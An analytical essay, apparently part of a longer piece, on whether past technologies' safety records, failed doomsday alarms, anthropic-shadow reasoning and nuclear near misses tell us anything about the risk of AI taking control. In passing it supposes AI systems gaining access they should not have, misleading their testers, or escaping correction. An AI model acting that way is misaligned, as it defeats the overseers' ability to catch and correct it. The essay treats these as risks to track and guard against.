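Much of the safety record of past technologies seems to depend on people having been able to respond to accidents. A plane crash killed some people but left everyone else able to act. Investigators could find the cause, and airlines could ground similar aircraft while they looked. So the fact that licenses projecting the record is roughly that accidents were small enough to learn from and that people could still change or withdraw the technology afterwards.

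Public alarm may have helped make past technologies safe. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a breakthrough provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation. He thinks the laws tend to protect established companies and suppress experiments, and the elevator is one of his examples. Some elevator laws may have done this, but elevators also have emergency brakes and regular inspections, partly because people were afraid of falling. Where fear helped make a technology safe, its safety doesn't show that the fear was pointless, let alone that we can do without fear next time.

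The licensing fact still holds for many harms from AI. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice hurts a limited number of people, and the company can correct it. The fact holds less well for other harms. Millions of copies of one model share the same faults, so they may fail together. Investigators may also have trouble finding the cause. Miller's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges while feeding normal readings to the operators, to whom the damage looked like ordinary wear. If Tooze is right about the money, a government might also learn exactly what was wrong with an AI system and still be unwilling to withdraw it.

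People who warn that AI could take control are describing an accident after which nobody could make corrections. The Comet's history is not evidence against that warning, because airliners became safer only through corrections that people were free to make.

### The anthropic shadow

A technology that ended civilisation would have left no historians to record it, which looks like a serious bias in the historical record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that a bias of this kind leads us to underestimate the frequency of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum post, extended the idea to people who predict the end of the world. We can only observe their predictions failing, because we would not survive a correct one, so for all we know they are good at predicting.

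To see how the effect works, suppose that 1,000 planets each have an even chance of a vast eruption in some period, and that life survives such an eruption one time in ten. About 500 planets have an eruption, and life survives on 50 of them. Together with the 500 that had no eruption, that makes 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high. If eruptions were always fatal, survivors would never find one in their planet's past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we can draw no confidence from history about events that would certainly wipe us out.

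Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The 1,000 planets all had the same known chance of an eruption, whereas real survivors do not know their chance and want to infer it from their record. Modelling that inference requires planets with different chances. Suppose there are a million dangerous planets, each with a one in two chance of an eruption per period, and a million safer ones, each with a one in eleven chance. Life again has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods the numbers are as follows.

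| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Life has survived | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Life has survived, with exactly one eruption on record | about 540 | about 38,600 |

Suppose a geologist on one of the surviving planets finds exactly one eruption in eleven periods. Among the survivors, about 39 per cent of dangerous planets have this record and only 10 per cent of safer ones. So given that life has survived, the record favours danger by about four to one, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues had in mind. But survival itself favours safety by about 280 to one, because life survived on hardly any of the dangerous planets. Combining the two, the odds are about 72 to one that the geologist's planet is one of the safer ones, where eruptions happen about as often as its record suggests. Thomas calls leaving out the evidence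 from survival a form of base-rate neglect.

He also imagines Jill, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she can take the frequency of eruptions at face value. Jack, on Earth, has the same facts as Jill. He also knows that he is Jack, but it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

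Thomas seems to be right that our survival is just as informative even though we could not have observed our own extinction. But Thomas grants that the argument depends on the disputed question of how to reason about chances when chance also affects how many people exist. Turchin (2022) still defends the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*, arguing that a catastrophe may be long overdue and that small human actions could set it off.

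Optimists may therefore count humanity's survival in their favour, but it doesn't count for much here, because few past technologies could have ended civilisation. Véliz was responding to claims that AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity by 2030. Suppose that five earlier technologies each carried a 10 per cent risk of doing so. The chance of coming through all five is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

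so we would more likely than not be here even if the risks had been that high. Adding bicycles and telephones to the list would not help, since nobody thought that they could kill everyone.

An ordinary selection effect remains, and one of Thomas's own examples illustrates it. David finds ten people over a hundred who eat a Mediterranean diet, none of whom has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he looked for people who had lived that long. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and found that they all reached a hundred, it would have been excellent evidence. A podcast that looks for foolish fears likewise chooses its cases by how they turned out.

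### Near misses

The geologist in the example learned something from an eruption that did not kill everyone. A yes-or-no count of catastrophes throws that information away.

There has been no nuclear war since 1945. But in January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a false alarm, which had been triggered by satellites detecting sunlight on clouds.

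Suppose that once every ten years there is an incident with a one in twenty chance of starting a nuclear war. The chance of getting through eighty years without a war is then 0.95^8, or about 66 per cent. A clean record is therefore likely, even though the chance of a war in the next hundred years is about 40 per cent. If each incident has only a one in a thousand chance of starting a war, the chance of a war in the next hundred years is about 1 per cent. Eighty years with eight incidents and no war is consistent with both forecasts.

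Choosing between them requires looking at the incidents in detail. A near miss is evidence of danger, but also that something prevented the disaster, so it matters a great deal whether several independent safeguards were still in place or everything depended on one officer's judgement.

A lack of near misses can be informative too. A commenter on the forum post thought the anthropic shadow was a weak argument about asteroids and supervolcanoes, because there seem to have been few or no near misses for total extinction. If fatal impacts were common, geologists should find traces of many nearly fatal ones. As a further check, Ćirković and colleagues suggest comparing craters on Earth with those on other bodies in the solar system, where our ancestors did not have to survive the impacts.

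AI companies and their regulators can keep the same kind of record, noting each time a system got access it should not have had or misled its testers, and what stopped it from doing more. An incident stopped by one alert employee is much less reassuring than one that any of three separate controls would have stopped.

### Ordinary harms and unprecedented ones

Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* observes that most inventions brought both good and bad results. That seems safe to project onto AI, because the reasons for it still apply. Companies sell products before anybody knows all their effects, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought them. So we can expect AI to do a good deal of ordinary harm, including some that nobody warned about. We can also expect people to reduce much of it once they notice, though this may take a long time. Hamilton warned about leaded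 petrol in 1925, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

Some forecasters estimate the risk of civilisation-scale harms by counting past disasters, not past alarms. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* does this on the ground that most stories about the future are too specific to be probable. Such a count does not depend on what people feared, which is an advantage. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes for a catastrophe from AI more capable than people, while accepting that such an AI is in a real sense unprecedented. These are reasonable starting points, but forecasters still have to choose a reference class, and they have few cases to check that choice against.

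The failed alarms are therefore almost no reason to lower the estimated probability that AI will take control, and Miller's precedents are only a weak reason to raise it. The estimate has to be based mostly on evidence about AI systems and the people who run them, some of which is available before any disaster. For example, a government can test whether it could withdraw a widely used AI system by asking hospitals and banks to work without it for a day.
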